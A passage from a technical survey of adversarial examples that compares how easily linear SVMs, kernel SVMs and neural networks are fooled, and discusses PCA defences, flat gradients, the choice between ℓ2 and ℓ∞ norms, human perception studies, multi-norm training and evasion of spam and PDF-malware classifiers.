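| Network | Fast gradient, ℓ2 | 1.5 | 72.4% |
| Network | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 1.0 | about 65% |
| Network | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 1.5 | 90% |
| Network | Fast gradient sign, ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 41.6% |
| Network | Fast gradient sign, ℓ∞ | 0.11 | 91.6% |

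A fast gradient sign perturbation that changes each of 784 pixels by only 0.05 has an ℓ2 length of 1.4. The fast gradient attack reached almost the same success rate with a length of 1.0, as expected from an attack designed for ℓ2.

### How much of the gap comes from the attack

Bhagoji and colleagues say the network appears more robust than the SVM in ℓ2, but they note that only the SVM faced an optimal attack. Their Carlini–Wagner results allow an estimate of how much the difference in attacks matters.

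The paper doesn't report all the attacks at the same success rate, but straight lines between the reported points give rough budgets for fooling 65% of the images:

| Classifier and attack | ℓ2 budget for 65% success | Multiple of the SVM's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, optimal | 0.22 | 1 |
| Network, Carlini–Wagner | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Network, fast gradient | 1.38 | 6.4 |

The stronger attack reduces the gap from a factor of 6.4 to 4.6, so the weakness of the fast gradient attack explains only a small part of the gap.

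The Carlini–Wagner attack can miss the smallest perturbation too. In the exact searches on very small networks, it missed by up to 47% on a single image. If the true distances here were all 47% shorter than the attack found, an attacker would still need a budget of 0.53 against the network, about 2.4 times the budget needed against the SVM. This is only a rough check, because those searches used a different network and the ℓ∞ norm.

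The legal range of pixel values may matter about as much as the choice of attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps pixels within that range, but the printed formula for the SVM attack does not, so it can darken pixels that are already black. If half of the squared length of a typical SVM step came from such illegal changes, a legal attack would need a step about 1.4 times as long, which would shrink the gap from a factor of 4.6 to about 3.3.

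The printed SVM formula omits the biases, which could have had the opposite effect. If the program also omitted them, it would sometimes have moved images toward the wrong boundary. Success depended on how the SVM classified the altered image, so this error could only have made the SVM look harder to fool than it was.

### The same preprocessing almost closes the gap

The defence in the 2017 study is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training images vary most. The defender keeps the top few directions, called components, and trains a new classifier on the images projected onto them. In the tests below, the attacker knows about the projection and attacks the projection and classifier together.

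Bhagoji and colleagues explain why this should help a linear SVM. If a component hardly varies between images, it can influence the score only through a large weight. An attacker who moves along the weight vector exploits those large weights. In their plot of an MNIST SVM's weights, many low-variance components had large weights. (The component with the most variance had the largest weight, because it separates the classes well.) Tanay and Griffin had described the same weakness geometrically, as a boundary tilted along directions in which the data barely vary.

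Keeping only 40 components lowered the SVM's clean accuracy from 91.5% to 89.0% and the network's from 97.5% to 96.7%. The effect on the budget needed for a success rate of 90% was much larger:

| Training data | Linear SVM, optimal attack | Network, Carlini–Wagner | Network ÷ SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels | 0.36 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 40 principal components | 1.97 | 2.16 | 1.1 |

The SVM figures are again linearly interpolated between reported points. By these estimates, the SVM trained on 40 components was harder to fool than the undefended network, although it was still linear and less accurate. The large gap in robustness between the undefended classifiers therefore can't be due to linearity alone. Much of it seems to come from the weight the ordinary SVM gave to directions in which digits hardly vary.

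PCA can be understood as a form of regularisation, the penalty on weights during training. Suppose the SVM trains on transformed inputs Bx and learns a weight vector u. Its score is then u·Bx + b, so its weight vector in terms of the original pixels is w = Bᵀu. For an invertible B, the usual penalty ½‖u‖₂² becomes

½ wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w

(The paper prints BBᵀ instead of BᵀB, which is not the same matrix in general.) If B halves a component, the penalty for a given weight on that component is four times as large. In the extreme case, B drops the component and the classifier can't put any weight on it.

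An ordinary SVM's constant C is less selective, because it changes the penalty on all directions by the same factor. Retraining on attacked images did even less, since Bhagoji and colleagues found that it had an extremely limited effect on the robustness of linear SVMs.

### One defence, three different gains

How much the projection helped the network depends on which attack did the measuring. These are the results for 40 components:

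| Attack | Norm | Increase in budget for 60% success | Success at a fixed budget, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | ℓ2 | 1.5 times | 41.4% → 16.7% at 1.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ2 | 1.7 times | 65% → 29.5% at 1.0 |
| Fast gradient sign | ℓ∞ | 2.2 times | 41.6% → 10.1% at 0.05 |

The fast gradient and Carlini–Wagner attacks both use ℓ2, so the difference between 1.5 and 1.7 comes from the attacks. A weak attack usually makes a classifier look more robust, but it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the benefit of a defence. Here the fast gradient attack overstated the budgets for both the defended and undefended networks, and their ratio was slightly lower than under the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack.

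The gain also depends on the chosen success rate. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, it was 1.7 at a 60% success rate but only 1.44 at 90%, where the budget rose from 1.5 to 2.16.

At a fixed budget, the defence cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign attack by a factor of 4.1. It cut the success rate of the fast gradient attack by a factor of 2.5 at a budget of 1.0, but by only 1.8 at a budget of 1.5. Such factors shrink as the budget grows, because an attack with a large enough budget succeeds on nearly every image, with or without the defence.

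According to the paper's summary, the defence reduces success rates by a factor of "around 2–50". The top of that range comes from the linear SVM at a budget of 0.5, where a projection onto 80 components cut the success rate of an attacker who didn't know about the defence from 99% to 2%. An attacker who did know succeeded 19.75% of the time, so the reduction was about fivefold.

The results also depend on the data. Bhagoji and colleagues trained a linear SVM to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from 561 measurements derived from smartphone sensors, with a clean accuracy of 96.7%. The optimal attack needed a budget of 0.65 to fool it 90% of the time, compared with about 0.36 for the digits. Projecting onto 70 components raised this budget to 0.93, an increase of about 43%, though the paper calls it a doubling. On the digits, projections had multiplied the SVM's budget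 by five or six.

The defence also barely helped a convolutional network that classified 98.9% of the clean digits correctly. The researchers suggest that PCA removes some of the local detail that convolutional layers rely on.

### Malicious PDF files and flat gradients

Four years earlier, Biggio and colleagues also found that neural networks seemed harder to evade than linear SVMs, but they attributed this to the attack stalling.

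The classifiers were trained to tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones, using 500 of each. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's contents, each capped at 100. The attack could only increase the counts, since removing content from a PDF isn't feasible. It was limited by the total number of keywords added, which is the ℓ1 norm of the change. Each classifier's threshold was set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, and the experiment measured how many malicious files the classifier missed.

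The attack follows the gradient of the classifier's score g, which is high for files that look malicious. It also has an optional mimicry term, which draws the altered file towards known harmless ones. With this term, the attacker minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

where x₁ to xₙ are harmless files, d counts the differences in keywords, and h sets how quickly the attraction fades with distance. The constant λ sets the strength of the mimicry, and λ = 0 turns it off.

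Without mimicry, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM, regardless of C. The attack kept adding the keyword with the most helpful weight, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next.

For most malicious files, the neural networks' score was nearly flat, so the attack stopped after a few steps and the networks seemed much more robust than the linear SVM. With λ = 500, the mimicry term gave the attack a direction to follow, and the attack evaded the networks much more often. The same term made the attack less successful against the linear SVM because it moved the file away from the most direct route.

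Part of this flatness is harmless to a well-designed attack. The last sigmoid multiplies the gradient by g(1 − g), which is only about 0.0001 when g is 0.9999. That doesn't change the gradient's direction, and the algorithm of Biggio and colleagues rescales the direction to length 1 before every step anyway. The trouble is that the attack is supposed to stop once a step improves F by less than a small constant, which can happen early on a flat score even if the direction is good. (As printed, the stopping rule has its sign reversed and would end the attack after any step that lowered F.)

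An attacker could avoid this problem by minimising the score before the last sigmoid instead of g, much as Carlini and Wagner later used the scores before softmax. But the hidden units can saturate too, which would also flatten this score. The 2013 experiment didn't separate these two causes, so it is unclear how much of the networks' apparent robustness would have remained after this change.

The attacker didn't need full access to the classifier. Without mimicry, an attack computed on a substitute trained on 100 files was only slightly less successful than one computed on the real classifier. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) reports the SVM experiments again, with published code and data, but leaves out the neural networks.

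### Kernel SVMs with narrow kernels

The PDF experiment also included an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which was harder to evade than the linear one. A kernel SVM replaces the weighted sum of features with a weighted sum of similarities to training points:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₂²) + b

Each xᵢ is a training point with label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and training sets the weights αᵢ. The constant γ controls the width of the kernel, with a larger γ making it narrower. At a distance of 5 from a training point, the similarity is 0.78 if γ = 0.01 but only about 0.000004 if γ = 0.5. The gradient contains the same exponential factor, so with a large γ the score is almost flat far from the training points.

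Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured what this does to an attack. They trained RBF SVMs to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart and gave gradient descent 30 steps to change each label. These are their results for turning 3s into 4s:

| γ | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% |
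| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% |

Narrowing the kernel seems to defend against the attack here while hardly changing accuracy. The pattern was similar with all ten digits. At γ = 0.5 the attack succeeded on only 24.4% of the images, whereas it always succeeded against linear SVMs.

Han and Rubinstein then changed the attack. If f₁ is the highest class score and f₂ the second highest, plain gradient descent only tries to lower f₁. It can lower both scores together and never change which is higher. Their new attack lowers the ratio f₁/f₂ instead, by stepping against

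∇(f₁/f₂) = (f₂∇f₁ − f₁∇f₂)/f₂²

When both scores are positive, f₁ is the larger one, so the formula gives more weight to raising the competing class's score than to lowering the current class's. The attacker therefore moves towards another class, not just away from the current one. The mimicry term was meant to have the same effect.

This attack fooled the ten-digit RBF SVMs with γ = 0.5 on every image tested. In one pair of SVMs trained on the same images and attacked in the same way, the average ℓ1 change was 17.8 for the RBF SVM and 19.3 for the linear SVM. The average was lower for the RBF SVM in all five pairs in the study. The RBF SVMs had looked about four times as safe as the linear ones, but they were slightly easier to fool once the attack worked. They were also more accurate on clean images, at about 95% compared with 89%. Neither average ℓ1 change is a true minimum distance, so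 the small difference between them is only weak evidence about which type of SVM is easier to fool.

The ratio attack also has limits. On USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, the second-highest score was always negative, so lowering the ratio didn't reliably bring the two scores together. The attack still succeeded on 71.2% of those images, compared with 38.2% for gradient descent. It can't work with only two classes, because the scores are always equal and opposite and their ratio never changes. Nothing in this study therefore contradicts the low success rates for turning 3s into 4s, but the ten-digit results make those rates weak evidence of robustness.

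Regularisation alone can change how a linear SVM compares with a network. For one linear SVM in the study, the average ℓ1 change under gradient descent was 28.5 with C = 1,000 and 18.7 with C = 20,000, about a third less. The SVM with C = 20,000 was more fragile but also more accurate, at 91.4% compared with 89.0%. A comparison between a linear SVM and a network therefore applies to one choice of C, and the result could differ noticeably for another. C made little difference in the PDF experiment, where a handful of keywords was enough for evasion at every value tried.

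### A comparison from 2026

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, including Bhagoji, returned to the question with stronger attacks and more data in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026). They compared SVMs and other kernel classifiers with fully connected and convolutional networks. Their main experiments used the Gaussian (RBF) kernel and the less smooth Laplacian kernel. They didn't include linear SVMs, so the results don't directly update the 2017 gap.

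The design removes some of the earlier confounds. Every classifier faced the same repeated gradient attacks under the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. The researchers chose the settings for each type of classifier that gave the best clean accuracy on separate validation data, and tuned none for robustness. They estimated minimum distances on 388 Fashion-MNIST images that all the models had classified correctly, so differences in accuracy didn't affect the choice of images.

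On Fashion-MNIST and two collections of handwritten characters, the kernel classifiers generally lost accuracy more slowly than ordinary networks as the attack budget grew. The accuracy gap reached 40 percentage points in some ten-class tests. Accuracy on clean images doesn't always explain this gap. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, an SVM with a Laplacian kernel was only 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the fully connected network before any attack.

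Some kernel classifiers even did better than networks trained on attacked images. These are the accuracies on KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, under an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255:

| Classifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Gaussian kernel | 73.4% |
| LeNet, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | 16.2% |
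| Ridge regression, Gaussian kernel | 12.5% |

The three kernel classifiers in the table have the same mathematical form and differ mainly in the loss used to train them, so a gap between 73.4% and 16.2% is surprising. Their kernels may have different widths, since the researchers tuned each one separately, or the attack may have failed against the logistic regression.

Yadav and colleagues tested for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs at nearby points instead of computing it directly. SPSA exposed masking in classifiers that approximate the Laplacian kernel with random features, but not in the other families. This is useful evidence that the other families' gradients don't point the wrong way, but weaker evidence that their scores aren't flat around the input, because sampling nearby points will probably also show little change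 where the score is flat.

Flat regions are the main worry here. Yadav and colleagues found that narrower kernels were more robust, the same pattern Han and Rubinstein saw before their ratio attack reached 100%. The 2026 paper cites that earlier study for the extra robustness of less smooth kernels but doesn't mention the attack that overcame it. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel classifiers, but consider this unlikely because the classifiers' loss should be smooth. However, a smooth loss can still be flat, as it was for the RBF SVMs of 2017.

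The choice of attacks also leaves some doubt about the 73.4%. The paper refers to AutoAttack, but its experiments used only ordinary PGD and the AutoAttack component that adjusts its own step size and follows the cross-entropy loss. An attack on the difference or ratio of the two highest scores would have tested the figure more directly.

The ranking also changed with the data. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional LeNet was about as robust as the kernel classifiers to ℓ2 attacks and more robust to ℓ∞ attacks. WideResNet-28-10, a much larger convolutional network, had higher clean accuracy than LeNet but lost accuracy faster as the budget grew.

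## How the choice between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes the result

The choice of norm can affect which classifier looks more robust, as it did for LeNet and the kernel classifiers on CIFAR-10. It can also change how much two attacks appear to differ, as it did for FGS and DeepFool on MNIST.

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 2 is enough to turn four black pixels white. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can't turn even one black pixel white, but it allows a change of 0.3 in all 784 pixels of a digit, which far exceeds the ℓ2 budget.

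### Equal budgets and matched budgets

To first order, an FGS step raises the loss by ε‖∇J‖₁ and an FG step raises it by ε‖∇J‖₂. The ratio of these increases depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels. If all d entries have the same size a, the ℓ1 norm is d·a and the ℓ2 norm is √d·a, so the ratio is √d. If only one entry is non-zero, the two norms are equal.

Here are the predicted rises in loss for two gradients with 784 entries and an ℓ2 length of 1:

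| Attack | Budget | All entries equal | One non-zero entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGS | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| FG | ℓ2, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| FG | ℓ2, 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

When the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are set to the same number, FGS does up to 28 times as much damage as FG. This comparison favors FGS because an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 allows far smaller changes than an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) matches the budgets by the typical change per pixel, which makes the ℓ2 budget √d times the ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ2 attacker can then use every perturbation available to the ℓ∞ attacker and many others, so FG does at least as much first-order damage as FGS.

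The bottom right entry is unrealistic, because FG would have to change one pixel by 2.8 when the legal range is 1 wide. Clipping would cut the rise to 1 or less. An ℓ2 attacker with a large budget can't always concentrate it as much as the formula requires.

Real gradients lie between the two extremes. If the entries were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the ratio of the gradient's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm would be about 0.8√d, or 22 for 784 pixels. In the experiments of Bhagoji and colleagues, FGS with a budget of 0.05 and FG with a budget of 1.0 made the network misclassify almost the same share of digits. If both attacks therefore raised the loss by the same amount, the ratio for that network was about 20, so its gradients were spread over much of the image.

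### The effect of image size

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a sign step changes a linear score by ε·m·n, where m is the mean absolute weight and n the number of inputs, so the change grows in proportion to n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that m usually isn't constant. Programs start training from random weights, and to keep the outputs of each layer at a steady size they give a unit with d inputs weights of typical size 1/√d. For a single linear unit, a sign step then changes the output by about

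ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d

The ℓ2 norm of the same weights is about 1, whatever d is. FG with a fixed budget therefore does the same damage at every image size, while the damage from FGS grows in proportion to √d. If the ℓ2 budget also grows with √d, to keep the change per pixel the same, the damage from both attacks grows at the same rate. Going from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels multiplies d by 64 and the damage by 8.

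Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that this holds at the start of training for a broad class of ReLU networks, including fully connected and convolutional ones. The scale of the random weights exactly offsets the number of paths from input to output, so the network's design hardly matters. The theorems don't cover residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged and are standard in modern image networks.

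The proof no longer applies after training, because training changes the weights. To test trained networks, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. At each size, they trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters, using various strengths of PGD training. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew linearly with √d, and vulnerability rose with it, while clean accuracy didn't depend on image size. Stronger PGD training weakened the dependence on size and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

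The dependence on size was essentially the same when the researchers started from real photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, sorted into 12 classes, and shrank them. The effect therefore does not seem to come from enlarging images by copying pixels, which adds no information. PGD training also gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-sized photographs than on the shrunken ones, so reducing resolution is not a good defence.

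Tanay and Griffin's linear SVMs behaved differently. Enlarging the digits left the change needed per pixel the same, whereas it would have been about seven times smaller if vulnerability had grown with √d. The starting weights may explain the difference. SVM training penalises large weights, which favours equal weights on copies of the same pixel. A network starts with different random weights on the copies, and ordinary training does little to remove these differences because the copies always match in the training images. An attacker who changes the copies separately can exploit the differences. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks keep something like their initial gradients away from the training points, which would fit this explanation. They also found larger gradients on test images than on training images, and the gap grew with √d.

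The image-size experiments used an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one grey level in an 8-bit image. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 40 times larger. A first-order approximation should work well over such a short distance, but it may not over a longer one, given how much the gradients changed along Sotoudeh and Thakur's attack paths. The √d law is therefore well supported for very small perturbations of trained networks, but these experiments don't establish it at the budgets most studies use.

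### Does an equal change to every pixel match human vision?

In their 2017 table, Bhagoji and colleagues justify FGS by saying that constant scaling for each pixel "models perception better", but they give no evidence for this. Goodfellow and colleagues originally justified the ℓ∞ limit instead by the precision of digital images, which often store only 256 levels per pixel. They argued that a classifier should not react to a change too small for the file to record, and such a limit applies to each pixel separately.

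That argument depends on how image files store pixel values rather than on what people can see, and it applies only to changes smaller than one grey level. It can justify the ε of 0.007 used on GoogLeNet, but not the ε of 0.25 used on MNIST, which is 64 grey levels.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reviews 32 widely cited papers on attacks, 27 of which used a pixel norm. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that such norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

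They then tested the assumption on people. Each participant saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step, stopping when the picture looked just noticeably different. The researchers recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all the attention checks. If people noticed changes according to some norm, all the just-noticeable pictures of the same animal would lie at about the same distance from the original. They didn't:

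| Norm | Picture | First perturbation | Second perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Cat | 8 × 12 rectangle: 35 | 101 × 101 square: 12 |
| ℓ2 | Macaw | PGD pattern: 1,049 | All pixels, uniform pattern: 4,402 |

(The figures are median distances, with pixel values from 0 to 255.)

No ℓp norm can predict when people will notice a perturbation. When the perturbation changed 288 red values at random places in the cat picture, people noticed it at a median of 62 grey levels, compared with 37 when it changed the same number of red values around the cat's eyes. An ℓp norm depends only on the number and size of the changes, so every such norm predicts the same threshold in both cases.

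Results for the panda picture test the claim about constant scaling more directly. One perturbation moved every colour value by the same amount towards the middle of the range, and people noticed it at a median of 9.5 grey levels. An FGS perturbation also changes every value by about the same amount, but its signs form a noisy pattern. People noticed it at a median ℓ1 distance which works out to about 4 grey levels per value. Equal changes to every pixel can be easier or harder to see depending on their pattern, which neither ℓ∞ nor ℓ2 measures.

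A threshold of 4 grey levels is also lower than the 8 and 16 that Kurakin and colleagues used on photographs of the same size. But participants could go back to the original at any time, while most viewers of an attacked image never see the original.

Sen and colleagues found that, of the measures they tried, the ℓ3 norm came closest to human judgement, though I would not read much into the exact value of 3.

 

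The criterion was how much the just-noticeable distances varied after each was divided by the size of the original image. Squaring a distance would keep all perturbations in the same order but make small ratios, and hence their spread, much smaller. The best measure by this criterion therefore depends partly on how each measure scales. The ℓ3 distances also still varied a good deal.

### What people see within the usual limits

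Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether people still recognise the object after a perturbation. They ran three online studies with 399 participants in total, one for each of ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 (the number of changed pixels). Each participant labelled 25 small images. Some saw clean images, some saw images altered to fool a network, and others saw images altered within a similar limit to fool both the network and people. These were the participants' average accuracies:

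| Limit | Data | Clean | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, under 5% of pixels on average | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee that two images look alike, or even that people see the same object in both. Images can also look alike when the distance between them is large. A slightly shifted and rotated CIFAR-10 photograph looks almost the same as the original, but in two examples the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.8 and the ℓ∞ distance at least 0.87.

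The two CIFAR-10 studies don't support the claim that ℓ∞ fits perception better than ℓ2. An image with 3,072 values and an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 has an ℓ2 change of at most 5.5, so every image in the ℓ∞ study would have met the ℓ2 limit of 6. Yet people made more mistakes in the ℓ∞ study, so the search for misleading images under the ℓ2 limit probably missed some of the most misleading ones. Different people saw different photographs in the two studies, so the results don't prove that ℓ∞ fits perception worse.

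The ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 was about three times the usual 8/255, and the ℓ2 limit was 12 times the common value of 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that fooling people may be impossible within tighter limits. They took the ℓ∞ value from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had applied it to preprocessed images on a different scale, so 0.1 may not represent the same amount of change in both papers.

In a smaller study, *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants picked the five images most similar to an original from a set of up to 20. On average, their choices differed from each other by less than one image, but from the ℓ1-distance ranking by more than one. People seem to agree on what looks similar, so a better measure of similarity should be possible.

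### Measures designed for perception

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images, with 1 meaning identical. Sharif and colleagues found that its scores can be too high or too low. Two portraits with different people's faces scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for one of the portraits and a noisy copy of it. A horse photograph and a slightly transformed copy scored only 0.36.

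Another approach compares the internal activity that two images produce in a neural network. Sen and colleagues measured this distance in the last hidden layer of Inception v3, and it matched human judgement less well than the pixel norms did. Just-noticeable changes to the macaw had a median distance of 13.6 along the PGD direction but only 1.8 for scattered red dots. However, they had computed the PGD perturbation against the same network. An attack that changes a network's output has to change its internal activity, so Inception v3 was a poor choice for measuring these distances.

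*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that LPIPS, a distance based on a network's internal activity, matches human perception much better than either pixel norm. When computed with AlexNet, an older image classifier, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with how noticeable people found adversarial examples, including those from ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and from attacks that recolour or warp the image. But LPIPS lacks the simple geometry of the pixel norms, so there is no formula like ε · sign(∇J) for the best step. An attacker might also find perturbations that exploit weaknesses in AlexNet.

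### Does training against one norm protect against the other?

By the norm inequality, resistance to perturbations in one norm guarantees a little resistance in the other. If a CIFAR-10 classifier resists every ℓ2 perturbation of an image up to length 0.5, it also resists every ℓ∞ perturbation of that image up to size 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. Resistance to ℓ∞ perturbations up to 8/255 guarantees resistance only to ℓ2 perturbations up to length 0.031. Any protection beyond these guarantees depends on the network and the data.

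Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on either the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm of the gradient, which to first order correspond to training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, respectively. Once the budgets were rescaled by √d, the two kinds of training gave almost the same balance of accuracy and vulnerability. The two gradient norms were nearly proportional across networks, so a penalty that lowered one also lowered the other. These tests used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 grey levels, which is small enough that first-order reasoning should work.

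*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that protection against attacks in one norm can't always carry over to another. Its example has one strong feature, which is usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and d weak features, which average +η for the first class and −η for the second. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can reverse the averages of all the weak features but can barely change the strong one. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but this uses the whole budget and leaves the weak features unchanged.

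Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker alters an input from the first class and the ℓ1 attacker alters one from the second. In both cases the strong feature is now usually +1 and the weak features have mean −η. The two altered inputs have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. Any classifier's average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always predicting the same class. The proof covers ℓ∞ with ℓ1 and certain other dual pairs, but not ℓ∞ with ℓ2. Earlier work had shown a trade-off for that pair on data arranged in two concentric spheres.

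On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found that training a network to resist attacks in one norm gave it almost no robustness to attacks in the other. A network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.3 classified 91.4% of digits correctly under that attack. Under ℓ2 perturbations of length 2, it classified only 11.3% correctly, compared with 8.5% for a network without adversarial training. A network trained against ℓ2 attacks classified 0.4% correctly under ℓ∞ attacks.

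The reason is specific to these digit images, in which most pixels are black. The ℓ∞-trained network had learned to ignore pixel values up to about 0.3, so an ℓ∞ attacker with that budget can't change the output through the black pixels. An ℓ2 attacker can raise a few of them well above 0.3. But the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD doesn't find these changes, and only gradient-free attacks revealed the weakness. The same gradient masking affected a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, which classified only about half of the digits correctly once the tests included gradient-free attacks.

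The result on CIFAR-10, this time for ℓ∞ and ℓ1, was milder and less symmetrical. The network trained against ℓ1 attacks was 53.4% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255, compared with 71.0% for the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. But the ℓ∞-trained network was only 16.4% accurate when the attacker could choose the more harmful of the two norms for each image. Training on the worse of the two attacks raised this accuracy to 61.1%, about 5 points below the best that could be expected without a trade-off.

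An attacker could also mix the norms, using a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. For a linear score, this gains nothing over the stronger attack alone. If the full attacks lower the score by A and B, the mixture lowers it by βA + (1 − β)B, which is never more than the larger of the two. The CIFAR-10 network came close to this prediction, with accuracy falling only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing an ℓ∞ perturbation with a small rotation and shift was more effective, lowering the accuracy of a network trained against both from 65.7% to 56.0%.

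*Adversarial examples and where to find them* is more optimistic, reporting that ℓ∞ training is surprisingly effective against other ℓp norms. It uses robustness curves, which show results over a range of budgets. Its finding needn't contradict the MNIST results, because a network can gain robustness at small ℓ2 distances and still fail at a distance of 2. How well robustness carries over depends on the data and the budgets as well as on the two norms.

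Researchers have continued to train against several norms at once. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights, reports the best results so far on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets:

| Set | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Larger | 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 |

In the smaller set, an ℓ∞ perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, so the ℓ2 budget allows every perturbation that the ℓ∞ budget does. With perfect attacks, the ℓ∞ test would find no errors that the ℓ2 test missed. In the larger set, ℓ∞ perturbations can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so each budget allows some perturbations that the other does not.

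Papers also use the same name for different measures of combined robustness. In *S2O*, "union accuracy" counts only images classified correctly under attacks in all three norms. In *Generalist++* (2025), "union" means the average accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The two measures can give very different results. For the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network of Tramèr and Boneh, the average accuracy over the two norms was 44.9%, but only 16.4% of images were classified correctly under attacks in both.

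*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) still reports lower robust accuracy for combined training under attacks that span ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, though more training data and a stronger signal in the images both helped.

### Spam, malware and tables

Many spam filters record only whether each word is present, as 1 or 0, and the ℓ∞ norm is useless for limiting changes to such features. A budget below 1 allows no change, and a budget of 1 allows the spammer to change every word in the message. The ℓ2 norm works better, since changing k words has a length of √k, but this length depends only on the number of words changed, which could be counted directly.

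*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu et al., 2017) uses ℓ1 to measure attacks that change only a few features. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, so the matching defence penalises the largest weight, which spreads the weights evenly. Suppose a message has a spam score of 5 and contains ten words whose weights add up to 10. If each word has a weight of 1, the spammer must remove five of them to reach the boundary. If one word has a weight of 5.5, removing that word is enough.

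Among linear SVMs with different penalties, tested on spam and malicious PDF files, the one that penalised the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. The standard SVM, whose penalty suits ℓ2 attacks, was less secure. A penalty on ‖w‖₁, which suits ℓ∞ attacks, sets many weights to zero and leaves the classifier dependent on a few features, which makes it easier for a spammer to evade.

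Even ℓ1 doesn't fully describe the PDF attack, because the attacker can only add keywords. In these tests, one SVM was more secure than the standard SVM even though its weights were less uniform, because a large weight is harmless if the attacker would have to remove a keyword to exploit it.

Tables of personal or financial data pose a further problem because their columns have different units. In a loan application, a change of 1 might mean a year of age, a dollar of income or an extra bank account. Rescaling the columns makes the numbers comparable, but equal changes can still take different amounts of effort, and an applicant can't change some entries at all. A measure that weights each feature by how hard it is to change, like the one Lowd and Meek used for spam in 2005, fits such data better than a single ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit.
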